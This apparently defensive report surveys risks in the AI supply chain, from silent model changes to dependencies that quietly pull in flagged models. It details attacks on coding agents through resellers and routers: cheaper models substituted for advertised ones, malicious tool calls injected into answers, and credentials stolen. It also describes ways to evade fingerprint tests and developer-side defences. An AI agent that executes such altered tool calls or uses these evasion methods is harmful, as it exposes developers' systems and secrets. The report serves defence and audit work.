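Such a test would probably have missed Anthropic's first fault for most of August, when the fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests and so would have changed only one or two of the 200 answers. At its peak of 16 per cent, the fault would have affected about 32 answers, and the developer would have noticed if most of those had changed. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, the test might also have reached only unaffected servers while some of the product's users were getting bad answers. User complaints are therefore a useful second source of evidence, as they were for Anthropic.

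The GPT-4 study suggests scoring an answer's format separately from its content, because a developer can often fix a formatting change by editing the prompt or removing a few characters. The test set should also include harmless requests that a filter might mistake for dangerous ones, such as debugging tasks, because the effects of the Fable 5 filter would have appeared there first. These tests show that answers have changed, but not why. Determining whether the API is serving a different model altogether is harder, and it matters more when a third party sits between the developer and the provider.

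### Fallback models and contracts

A fallback model is one the developer has already tested and can switch to when the main model fails. For Fable 5's customers, another Anthropic model would have been enough, because the order did not cover the company's other models. Cursor needed models from other companies, because OpenAI planned to withdraw all of its models. A downloaded model is the safest fallback against withdrawal, because nobody can withdraw a copy on the developer's machines. However, it may be less capable, and it carries the usual risks of downloaded models.

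Each fallback model needs its own prompt and regression test, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. If the fallback comes from another company, a second provider also receives users' data, under different retention terms. An automatic switch usually depends on an error message like the one Willison's script received. During Anthropic's 2025 faults, the API returned ordinary-looking answers of lower quality, which would not have triggered such a switch.

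A contract can require notice of changes, a minimum period before withdrawal, limits on retention and a list of contractors. In the Cursor case, the contract gave a large customer 76 days to find alternatives, but it also let OpenAI leave when the customer's owner changed. A developer negotiating such a contract should ask for a notice period at least as long as it takes to test and install a replacement. Most small developers have to accept the provider's standard terms. A contract could not have kept Fable 5 available against a government order; at best, it could have given customers a refund.

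## Resellers and routers between the developer and the model

Many developers reach a model through an intermediary instead of calling the provider directly. A reseller sells access to another company's model. A router is a service or program that forwards requests to one or more providers and relays the answers, and most resellers run one. Either way, the intermediary can read the developer's data and may return a different answer from the one the provider's model generated.

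### Why developers use intermediaries, and why encryption does not keep them out

Many resellers charge less than the provider, and some serve countries that the provider does not. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists China, Russia and Iran as places where developers cannot call OpenAI's API directly. Developers also use routers for convenience. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the commercial router OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. Its customers can switch models by changing a name in the request, so they can quickly replace a model that a provider withdraws.

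Requests and answers normally travel over encrypted connections, which stop eavesdroppers from reading them, but the router can read all of the text because it is at one end of each connection. The developer has entered the router's address in place of the provider's, so the developer's program encrypts its requests for the router. The router decrypts each request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection, then does the same with the answer in reverse.

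If F(x) is the provider's answer to a request x, a developer who goes through an intermediary receives

y = b(F(a(x)))

where a is whatever the intermediary does to the request and b is whatever it does to the answer. An honest intermediary may convert formats but otherwise leaves both alone. A dishonest one can add instructions to the request, alter the answer, or replace F with a cheaper model. It can also keep copies of x and y, which no test of the answers will reveal.

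Intermediaries can form chains, for example when one reseller buys access from another. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that every router in a chain can read and change the traffic, while the developer usually knows only the first.

### Shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues investigated whether resellers supply the models they advertise. They studied "shadow APIs", their term for services that sell indirect access to proprietary models such as GPT-5 through their own keys or credits, bypass the provider's regional restrictions, and don't disclose how they reach the provider. This definition excludes Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, which is a documented sales channel; OpenRouter, which discloses where it sends requests; and routers that developers run themselves with their own keys.

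The researchers found the services through code published with academic papers. Of 2,113 papers with code from two large AI conferences in 2024, 92 used a language-model API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. Searching GitHub for the same web addresses led to more projects and services, bringing the total to 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the study.

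The researchers audited three of the 17 services, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and claimed to offer all eight models in the test. This gave 24 endpoints, each being one model sold by one service. To identify the model behind each endpoint, the researchers used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool. It sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the known model whose list is closest.

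For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. For three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official API. Two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared to supply its ordinary chat model.

Four of the 11 mismatches may be fingerprinting errors or careless routing rather than fraud. In these cases, the endpoint matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller would rarely save money by supplying a better model than the customer ordered.

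But random errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged genuine endpoints in 3 per cent of tests and missed substitutions in 5 per cent. At that false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce about one false alarm. Hidden instructions added to requests might also change a fingerprint, however, and none of the trial endpoints added any.

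A matching fingerprint did not guarantee normal quality. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but each answered only about 37 per cent of a set of US medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent through Google's own API. Their almost identical scores suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting, but it cannot be identified from the scores.

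A substitute can score almost as well as the model it replaces on a common benchmark. One service appeared to supply Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, under the name GPT-4o-mini. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen scored 42.93 per cent and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61 per cent. The gap was much wider in competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33 per cent and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44 per cent.

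Safety tests run through a reseller can be misleading too. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API but about 0.67 through the three services. A developer who tested through one of these services and later switched to Google would have underestimated the risk.

Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in accuracy or speed as evidence only that an endpoint does not reproduce the official one. A fingerprint that matches another model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it. They call a fingerprint mismatch a "deceptive model claim" but do not conclude that the operator intended to deceive. Their results cover three services over a limited period and do not extend to the other 14.

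### Tests of model identity

Fingerprinting can only name models that are in its reference collection. Irena Gao and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied software libraries) proposed Model Equality Testing in 2024, which needs no list of suspects. The tester sends the same prompts to the official API and the suspect one and collects many answers from each. If P is the distribution of the official answers and Q that of the suspect answers, the test assumes that

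P = Q

and calculates how often chance alone would produce two samples as different as these. If the probability is below 5 per cent, the tester concludes that the two APIs behave differently. The cause could be another model, but also a changed setting or a hidden instruction.

In the controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, this test wrongly flagged 4.67 per cent of honest endpoints and missed 18.67 per cent of substitutions. It also detected no difference between the official Gemini 2.5 Pro and one service's version on a set of mathematics problems, although the service's accuracy on them was 40 points lower. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that two APIs are equivalent.

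In 2025, Cai and colleagues audited APIs that serve open models and considered trusted hardware as an alternative to testing answers. Rank-based uniformity testing requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-5. Resellers can also try to defeat the tests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, cite GhostPrint, a method that trains a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

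### When a reseller diverts only some requests

A reseller can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it diverts a share r of requests at random, and a check recognises a diverted answer with probability s. The chance that n independent checks all miss the substitution is

(1 − r·s)^n

If a reseller diverts 10 per cent of requests and every diverted answer is recognisable, the probability that 30 checks all miss the diversion is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. That probability rises quickly as recognition becomes less reliable.

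| Diverted answers that a check recognises | Chance that 30 checks all miss | Checks needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 29 |
| 80% | 8% | 36 |
| 50% | 21% | 59 |
| 20% | 55% | 149 |

This assumes that checks never flag a genuine answer. Suppose instead that each check has LLMmap's error rates from the controlled trial, recognising 95 per cent of diverted answers and wrongly flagging 3 per cent of genuine ones. An honest reseller then has about a 60 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 checks. If the developer accuses a reseller only after three alarms, the chance of accusing an honest one falls to about 6 per cent, but the chance of missing one that diverts 10 per cent of requests rises to about 27 per cent. Real checks would do worse, because LLMmap needs several answers for each decision.

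The calculation also assumes the reseller cannot tell a check from an ordinary request. If the reseller recognises the test questions, or treats new accounts well for a while, more checks of the same kind won't help.

### Twenty services compared with the official APIs

In a November 2026 study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 services that sold access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. They asked each question five times through each service and five times through the official API, then compared the scores.

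To find out how much substitution this test could detect, they first mixed real and substitute answers in known proportions. For Astra, the test flagged these percentages of the simulated mixtures:

| Share of Astra's answers replaced | By Claude Haiku 4.5 | By GLM-4.5-Flash | By GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.1 | 53.7 | 0 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 77.7 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

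In a simulation, a reseller that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, almost always escaped detection, even when 125 answers were checked. The simulation is also optimistic about detection, because the researchers chose the questions by looking at the same substitute answers they used in it.

The test flagged seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and the researchers did not pick the services at random. A low price is therefore a reason for suspicion but not a reliable guide. The largest gap in accuracy was at a cheap service whose Opus 5 answered 40.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the official model.

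Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. It flagged six of the nine services again and two others for the first time. One of those two charged the official price and had matched the official Astra in the first round, but now scored 24.8 points lower. Some of its answers to a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature were correct, while others stated that the prize had not yet been awarded. These mixed answers are consistent with the service sending part of its traffic to an older model, but they don't prove it. The researchers did not measure how often the official API's own results would change like this between rounds, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

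The researchers also compared token counts, which determine the bill. For one question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while three services reported more than 4,400. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens on identical requests. These services may have added long hidden instructions or reported false numbers. The researchers could read the account balance at only one of the five, and it charged for the extra tokens, so a discount per token does not necessarily lower the cost. Developers with an official account can run the same comparison with a few requests.

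### Routers that change answers and use stolen credentials

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that tamper with a model's answers or steal from their users. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, with passwords and keys planted as bait.

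The researchers examined the agent's tool calls, which are the model's instructions to the agent's software, such as an instruction to run a command. They counted a router as malicious only if it changed a tool call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a detailed summary of the study (Crosley, 2026).

| Finding | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
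|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Somebody used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues cite the study as finding 9 routers that injected malicious tool calls and 18 that abused credentials. The first figure is correct. The second adds the wallet case to the 17 cloud credential cases, which is right only if the wallet case involved a different router. The routers counted also may not have abused the credentials themselves, because the study counted a router if anyone later used a credential that had passed through it. In a chain of routers, that could have been the operator of another router.

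About 2 per cent of the routers in the study injected code, but this rate cannot be generalised to all routers because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. The study did not test well-known services such as OpenRouter. It is also weak evidence on whether paid routers are safer than free ones. If both leaked credentials at the same rate, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of finding no leaks in a sample of 28 paid routers.

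One router began injecting code only after 50 requests, so a developer who ran 30 checks on a new account would have missed it. Another targeted only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking the user. Other routers in the study may have attacked only under conditions that the researchers did not test.

Even an honestly run router can pass traffic to someone hostile. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoy routers on the internet, and other people's services started sending traffic through them. The decoys received 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, containing 99 credentials in readable form. The users had chosen a different router and could not see that their requests were reaching the decoys.

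### Why altered answers matter more for agents

A person can ignore an altered chatbot answer, check it or ask again, but an agent's software runs the model's tool calls, often with the developer's own permissions. An altered call can therefore read private files, change a product's source code or install software that stays after the session ends. Because the agent continues from the result, one altered call can also affect its later steps.

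Users may spot an altered command if the agent asks them to approve each one, but many turn approval off. In 401 of the 440 sessions on the decoy routers, the agent ran commands without asking. Even a user who reads every command may approve a harmful one if it looks like a normal part of the task.

Liu and colleagues found that none of the four agent programs they tested checked whether a tool call was the one the model had written. At least 99.6 per cent of the altered calls arrived in a valid format, though Crosley points out that a permission prompt or an isolated environment could have stopped them from running. Fu and colleagues tested how Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode responded to 400 malicious samples, and found that without added protection the agents' defence success rate was 0 per cent. The researchers made the alterations themselves, so the results show what a skilled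 attacker with control of a router could do, not how often such attacks happen.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from their 20 services. This doesn't contradict the router study, because Wu and colleagues tested different services, mostly sent single harmless requests, and never ran any commands. Their tests would not have triggered a router that acts only when an agent has automatic approval. Four services returned tool calls that the request had forbidden. All 30 calls were for a harmless dummy function, and 24 came from one service. The cause could have been the service or something further along the chain, but either way a product must enforce its own limits on what the agent may do.

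### Checks on the developer's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install without anyone's help. The best one blocks commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1.0 per cent of harmless commands, but it failed to stop any of the attacks the researchers designed to evade it.

A second defence flags tool calls that look unusual. It caught 89.0 per cent of plain attacks but only about half of the disguised ones, and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless calls. The third logs requests and answers, which helps establish afterwards what a bad router saw or changed but does not prevent attacks. The researchers generated the samples behind all these figures, so results in real use may differ.

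None of the three stops a router from copying secrets. A developer can limit the damage by keeping passwords out of prompts and out of files the agent reads, and by giving the agent keys that grant as little access as possible and are easy to replace.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Developers can run their own router instead of using a stranger's, but then they depend on whoever writes the software. LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source router, lets a firm reach many providers through one program that holds the firm's keys for all of them. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fu and colleagues report that these versions stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

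Accounts differ on how the attackers compromised LiteLLM. Help Net Security and the paper by Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to dependency confusion, in which installation software fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley says the attackers used a PyPI publishing token stolen through an earlier compromise of another program, Trivy. Crosley's account is more plausible because the malicious code appeared in new versions of LiteLLM itself, and publishing those normally requires the project's own credentials.

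Crosley puts the number of installs at 47,000. As with downloads from a model hub, this is not a count of victims.

A firm that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have received the malicious versions automatically, but it could not safely stay on that earlier version. On 1 October 2026, a public database of Python vulnerabilities added eleven entries for LiteLLM. The most serious flaw let any logged-in user make the router send the firm's provider keys to an outside address. Fixes had been available since 9 August, and Crosley found that none of the eleven entries listed version 1.97.0 or later as affected. A firm that had given untrusted people access to an affected version also needs to replace its keys, since stolen keys would still work after an upgrade.

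### Buying directly

Buying directly from the provider removes the intermediary and the risks it adds. The provider can still change the model, but no other company can. If the provider sells through a documented channel such as Azure OpenAI, the developer at least has a contract with an identifiable company.

A developer in a country that the provider does not serve may have no lawful way to buy directly. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from unsupported countries. A product built on a reseller's account in such a country can lose access to its model without notice, even if the reseller is honest.

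### Answers signed by the provider

A provider could sign its answers so that the developer can detect changes made on the way. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider compute

σ = Sign(sk; model name, tool call, reason for stopping, nonce)

where sk is the provider's secret key and the nonce is a random number that the developer includes in the request. The developer checks σ with the provider's public key before running the tool call. A router cannot alter the call or the model name without invalidating the signature, and the nonce prevents it from reusing an old answer. The researchers knew of no major provider that signed tool calls in this way.

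The signature in this proposal does not cover the request. A router could add instructions to the request, leave the nonce in place, and return a correctly signed answer to the altered request. Including a hash of the full request in the signature would reveal the change, but honest routers that convert requests between formats would also fail the check. A signature also cannot keep the request secret, because the router has already read it.

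Models send long answers in pieces, and an agent may act on an early piece before the answer is complete. A signature sent at the end can protect the agent only if it waits for the signature before acting.

### Routers in attested hardware

Xie, Wu and colleagues built AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read the traffic (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). The part that handles requests runs in an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read or change. Developers verify it through hardware attestation, a kind of signed record that could also document a training run.

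The operator publishes the program's source code. The developer reviews it, builds it and notes the resulting hash. Before each session, a small program on the developer's machine checks that the hash in the signed record matches and that the record belongs to the current connection. It sends the request only if both checks pass. The enclave decrypts the request, forwards the text unchanged to one of a few addresses fixed in its code, and returns the answer unchanged. The operator's other software still selects the account and handles billing, but has no access to the text.

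According to Xie and colleagues, some commercial routers already use enclaves, but customers can verify the enclave only after sending a request, by which time a fake enclave would have read the request.

In the researchers' tests, all the attacks from the router study worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. For a small request, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same router without protection. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte request, and each new session took another 12 milliseconds to open. Real providers typically took about a second to answer, so few users would notice the difference with small requests.

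The developer still has to trust the hardware maker to keep its signing key safe and the public certificate system to confirm that the enclave is talking to the real provider. The design does not protect against physical attacks on the machine or attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. The provider sees everything, as it would without a router.

Somebody competent must also have reviewed the code, which is feasible even for a small firm because the central part has only 851 lines. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in a test version to see whether AI coding agents could do the review. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, but a single missed flaw could expose the traffic.

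AEGIS still lets the router's operator see the size and timing of each piece of an answer. Earlier research showed that an observer can partly reconstruct a streamed answer from such measurements, and the operator is especially well placed to make them. One of the prototype's three destinations is OpenRouter, itself a router that reads the requests it receives, so AEGIS protects those requests only until they reach it.

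Unlike signed answers, AEGIS requires nothing from the provider, but the router's operator has to adopt it. A reseller that secretly supplies a cheaper model has no reason to adopt it. A large customer could make it a condition of buying, but a small developer can only look for a router that already offers it.

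## AI components that developers do not know they ship

Developers can check a model's file, publisher or supplier only if they know their product uses the model. Most products consist largely of third-party components, any of which can contain or call a model.

### How a model gets in unnoticed

A hypothetical firm sells a support-ticket system that collects customers' complaints and passes them to the right staff. The firm never decided to use AI, but four parts of its product use it.

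One part is a software package called ticket-mood, which marks angry messages so that staff answer them first. If the developer doesn't name a model, the package downloads a default one from Hugging Face the first time it runs. Real libraries also download models automatically. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a study of developers' online discussions, quotes a user of the transformers library who called this a "security hole" because the download could contain a trojan.

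The firm also pays an outside service to translate foreign-language tickets. An update to that service adds summaries written by a language model. The firm's own code doesn't change, so its developers may notice only if they read the supplier's release notes. If the supplier gets the language model from another company, that company now receives the tickets too. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar worry among users of the document-conversion tool docling about packages that "send your documents to some webservice" without disclosing it.

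A contractor wrote a firm's spam filter and delivered it as a folder of code with one large data file. The file held the weights of a model the contractor had downloaded and fine-tuned. The firm tested whether the filter caught spam but did not ask what the file contained.

The last part reads text from customers' screenshots. It came as a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Whoever built the image copied a text-recognition model into it, and the firm runs the image without inspecting its contents.

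### Following one package through the dependency list

A dependency list names the packages that a product uses, including those that its packages need in turn. The formal, machine-readable version is a software bill of materials (SBOM). *TAIBOM* (2025) describes three kinds of tool for producing one. Some read package metadata, build files and container images, some analyse compiled programs, and some search source code. For the ticket system, a tool that reads package metadata might give this result:

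| Part of the product | In the dependency list | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| ticket-mood | ticket-mood, transformers and the hub's download library, with their versions | The default sentiment model |
| Translation service | The supplier's connection package, if it has one | The language model on the supplier's servers |
| Spam filter | The libraries that the contractor's code needs | The weights in the data file |
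| Screenshot reader | The packages inside the container image | The text-recognition model |

The list omits the sentiment model because the tool looks for packages, and the model appears only as a name in the text of one of ticket-mood's source files. The model also isn't on the firm's machines when the firm generates the list before release. On the first live ticket, ticket-mood passes the name to transformers, which downloads the weights and saves them in a cache folder. A list generated after that will still omit the model if the tool looks only for packages.

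Pinning ticket-mood to one version fixes the name of the default model but not the model's version, unless the package's author also specified a model version. Two servers with identical dependency lists can therefore end up with different weights.

Ordinary software has a similar problem. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) studies code that a program relies on although its software bill of materials (SBOM) lists no matching component. A firm may check the path in its SBOM and declare a flaw harmless, even though the program can still reach the flawed code by a path the SBOM omits.

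### Flagged models in open-source software

Some models with public security warnings have spread widely into other people's software. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover files that can run code when a program loads them, backdoors built into a model's structure, and unsafe operations while the model runs.

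The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned versions and Spaces (hosted apps).

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
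| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 apps |

Of the flagged models, 22.1 per cent were mentioned in at least one GitHub project. Most of the 185 packages were container images, which are often deployed directly on servers.

A model the paper calls distilbert-student appears in all four places. It classifies text in several languages as positive or negative, so ticket-mood might use a model like it by default. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code. Nguyen and colleagues found its name 594 times in 449 repositories and in 82 Spaces. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to the safer safetensors format. Nobody had scanned most of the 24, though several had triggered warnings about their pickle files.

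One of the 449 repositories belongs to activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. A plug-in in the repository refers to the model, and the project publishes container images built from the same code. A firm that runs one of these images has a reference to a flagged model in its product without having chosen the model, and would have to read the plug-in's source code to find it.

### How developers' code loads the models

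To see how projects use flagged models, the researchers took the Python files that were not tests, replaced each flagged name with the same marker and traced where the marker went. They kept the 50 most frequent patterns for each AI framework and merged those that overlapped. The patterns fell into four types:

- The code passes the name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
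- It passes the name through a function that the developer wrote.
- It loads the model only under some condition, such as when there is no saved copy.

In the second and third types, the line that loads the model may contain only a variable or a file path. A reviewer has to trace that value back, perhaps through several functions, to learn which model the product uses. The conditions in the fourth type determined which model to load or whether to download it again. None of the recurring patterns checked the model's publisher or hash.

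This is good evidence that such checks are not routine, but some projects may still perform them. A search for the most frequent patterns will miss a precaution that only a few projects take. A firm may also check its models when it installs the product, and those checks would not appear in the Python code.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model and judged that 553 met the conditions for the relevant flaw. Of these, 272 used functions with no built-in protection against malicious pickle files, and 261 left out or switched off an available protection. The remaining 20 involved flaws that take effect when the model runs. In 48 places, the developer had also allowed the repository's own code to run.

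The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger because it includes calls to PyTorch that leave out the setting for restricted loading. Recent versions apply that setting by default, so such a call is risky only with an older version. The totals don't separate old versions from new ones.

### What a name match and a flag can prove

Finding a model's name in a repository does not prove that the product runs the model. The GitHub search covered every kind of file, and only 817 of the 5,040 repositories had a match in non-test Python code. In the rest, the name appeared in tests or non-Python files. The name found most often, 976 times in 350 repositories, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software.

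The count of packages is similarly weak because it includes any package whose repository mentions a flagged model, even if the package itself contains only the model's name, or not even the name. Nguyen and colleagues write that five repositories ship container images containing distilbert-student, but their method would not distinguish an image that contains the weights from one that contains a plug-in mentioning them.

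A flag also does not prove malice. The list includes Hugging Face's test model and YOLO11, an object detector under the account of its maker, Ultralytics. Scanners can be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' study of developers' discussions cites a complaint about a scanner that flagged harmless Mozilla model files. The 16,977 flagged models are only about 1.2 per cent of the 1.4 million repositories that Protect AI had scanned by April 2025, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of them. The study reports no case in which a flagged model harmed one of these projects.

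The study probably also undercounts in some ways, because it did not cover private code and missed names that a program assembles while it runs. Protect AI's scans also don't detect backdoors from poisoned training data. The count of 5,040 repositories is therefore a rough measure of possible exposure that could be too high or too low.

### What developers know about the models they ship

There is little direct evidence of how many developers ship a model without knowing it. CoSAI's framework on shared responsibility says that some do, but gives no number. The study of flagged models covers developers who wrote a model's name into their own code, and they usually know that they use the model, even if they have never seen the warning about it. It did not count people who install somebody else's package or run somebody else's container image, who are the most likely to be unaware. Nguyen and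 colleagues suggest that developers may not know about the risks or may put convenience first, and leave the question to future surveys.

Nguyen and colleagues' earlier study of developers' discussions comes closer. They trained a classifier to find posts about security among 2.2 million discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, and found 312,868. About 13 per cent of the posts in a sample they read were not about security, so the true total is probably nearer 270,000. Of the 753 confirmed security posts they sorted by topic, about 24 per cent mentioned insecure packages and 6 per cent mentioned exposed data.

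The complaints about automatic downloads and documents sent to a web service come from this study. They show that some developers were surprised by what a package did, but the paper doesn't report how common such complaints are. Developers can post only about what they have noticed, so these discussions are a poor guide to what they miss. The study concludes that developers often inherit weaknesses "without full awareness", but this is the researchers' interpretation, not a measured result.

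The same study describes how attackers published versions of the Ultralytics package that installed cryptocurrency miners. Developers of other software, including the image-generation program ComfyUI, raised the alarm after they noticed mining on their systems. They knew that they used Ultralytics, but they still learned of the compromise from its effects. The effects of a hidden model that leaks data or gives slightly wrong answers would be much less obvious.

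Evidence on ordinary software suggests that many firms would not notice a component even if a supplier listed it. In interviews with software organisations, *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) found that few produced software bills of materials (SBOMs) and that using other firms' SBOMs was "not yet happening". It cites an earlier study by Xia and colleagues, based on 17 interviews and 65 survey responses, that also found little use of them. These samples are small, and the questions were not about AI.

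Open-source projects also can't show how often commercial suppliers add AI to a product without telling customers. To measure awareness directly, researchers could ask developers to list the models in their products, then run each product and compare the list with the models it downloads and calls.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials extends an SBOM to the models, datasets and AI services in a product. The usual formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, which were both first made for ordinary software. CycloneDX records a model as a component with a name, version, identifier and licence, and has further fields for its datasets, limitations and intended use. SPDX 3.0 has separate fields for AI models and datasets. The topics covered by the model fields include training, limitations, safety risks and energy use.

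Government agencies have also agreed on what such a list should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued a list of minimum contents in May 2026, following an outline that Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, published in June 2025 as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 2026 list has seven groups of fields, covering the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Each model's entry should include its producer, version, licence, file hash and the earlier models from which it descends. Nguyen and colleagues found distilbert-student's 24 derivatives because their makers had recorded this ancestry on Hugging Face. A firm that uses one of the derivatives could trace the warning to its own model if its bill of materials recorded the same ancestry.

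The list is voluntary and adds to the fields for ordinary software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in other countries updated those fields in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces the US list of 2021.

The G7 group also wants each document to state when in the product's life it was generated, for example before, during or after the build (the step that turns source code into a finished program). Ticket-mood's default model would be missing from a document generated at any of these three points, because the model arrives only when the product first runs. The firm would have to add it by hand or generate the document from a running copy of the product.

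### How complete the bills are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool collects what a model's publisher has posted, writes it in CycloneDX format and scores the bill's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

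| Information in the bill | Share of models (%) |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100 |
| Licence | 73.1 |
| Link to source code | 58.7 |
| Datasets | 39.4 |
| Technical limitations | 16.7 |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8 |
| Description beyond placeholder text | 0.2 |
| Intended use | 0 |

The average score overstates how informative the bills are. Every bill gets 20 points for the fields that make it a valid file, and nearly all get 8 more for two basic entries about the model's purpose and supplier. Those 28 points make up about half of the average score before deductions, but readers can learn almost nothing from them about how one model differs from another.

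By contrast, none of the 97,940 bills includes intended use, probably because the tool doesn't extract it, since many publishers describe intended use on the model's page. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear. Other generators try to fill such gaps. *AIGen* (2026) presents one that produces SPDX files from the records of a developer's own AI tools and uses a language model to help write the entries, which someone would need to check.

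The exact version and the hash are the most useful entries for security, because a firm can compare them with a warning or with the file on its server. The OWASP tool records a version for every model, but the fields that Erfan and colleagues report do not include a hash of the weights, which is on the G7 list. A bill of materials can therefore score well without letting the firm confirm that it describes the file in its product.

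### Finding the models to list

The OWASP tool starts from a model's name, so it can describe a model the firm already knows about but can't find the one in ticket-mood.

Developers can look for unknown models by running the product on a test machine and recording what it downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found that packages for many different AI frameworks use the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models. A firm that logs calls to those functions will catch many default models, whichever package requests them. It can also block internet access and see which features fail. Both tests cover only the features that somebody tries, and a package may download a second model when it processes certain input, such as a message in Turkish.

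Neither test finds models already in the product, such as those in the spam filter and the screenshot reader. To find them, the firm can search its container images and contractors' deliveries for common model formats and unusually large files. It can also ask the contractor, who knows what is in the data file.

Even a good inventory doesn't alert developers to flaws by itself. For ordinary packages, free tools compare a project's dependencies with published flaws and alert its developers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, equivalent tools for models either don't exist or are immature, so Protect AI's warning about a model stays on the hub and doesn't reach the developers whose projects use it. They propose that the shared download functions should display such warnings and ask for confirmation. This would reach developers who have never heard of the model, provided that someone is watching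 the download. The G7 group likewise calls a bill of materials by itself "not sufficient" and wants firms to connect it to tools that track flaws, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

### Models behind a supplier's service

None of these searches would find the language model in the translation service, because the model runs on the supplier's machines and the firm's product contains only the service's address. The firm can see that it sends tickets to that address, but not whether the supplier's software, a language model or a human translator handles them.

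| Entry in the bill | Default model in ticket-mood | Model behind the translation service |
|---|---|---|
| Name and producer | In the package's code and on the hub | Only if the supplier discloses them |
| Version | The hub's version identifier | "Unknown", unless the supplier gives one |
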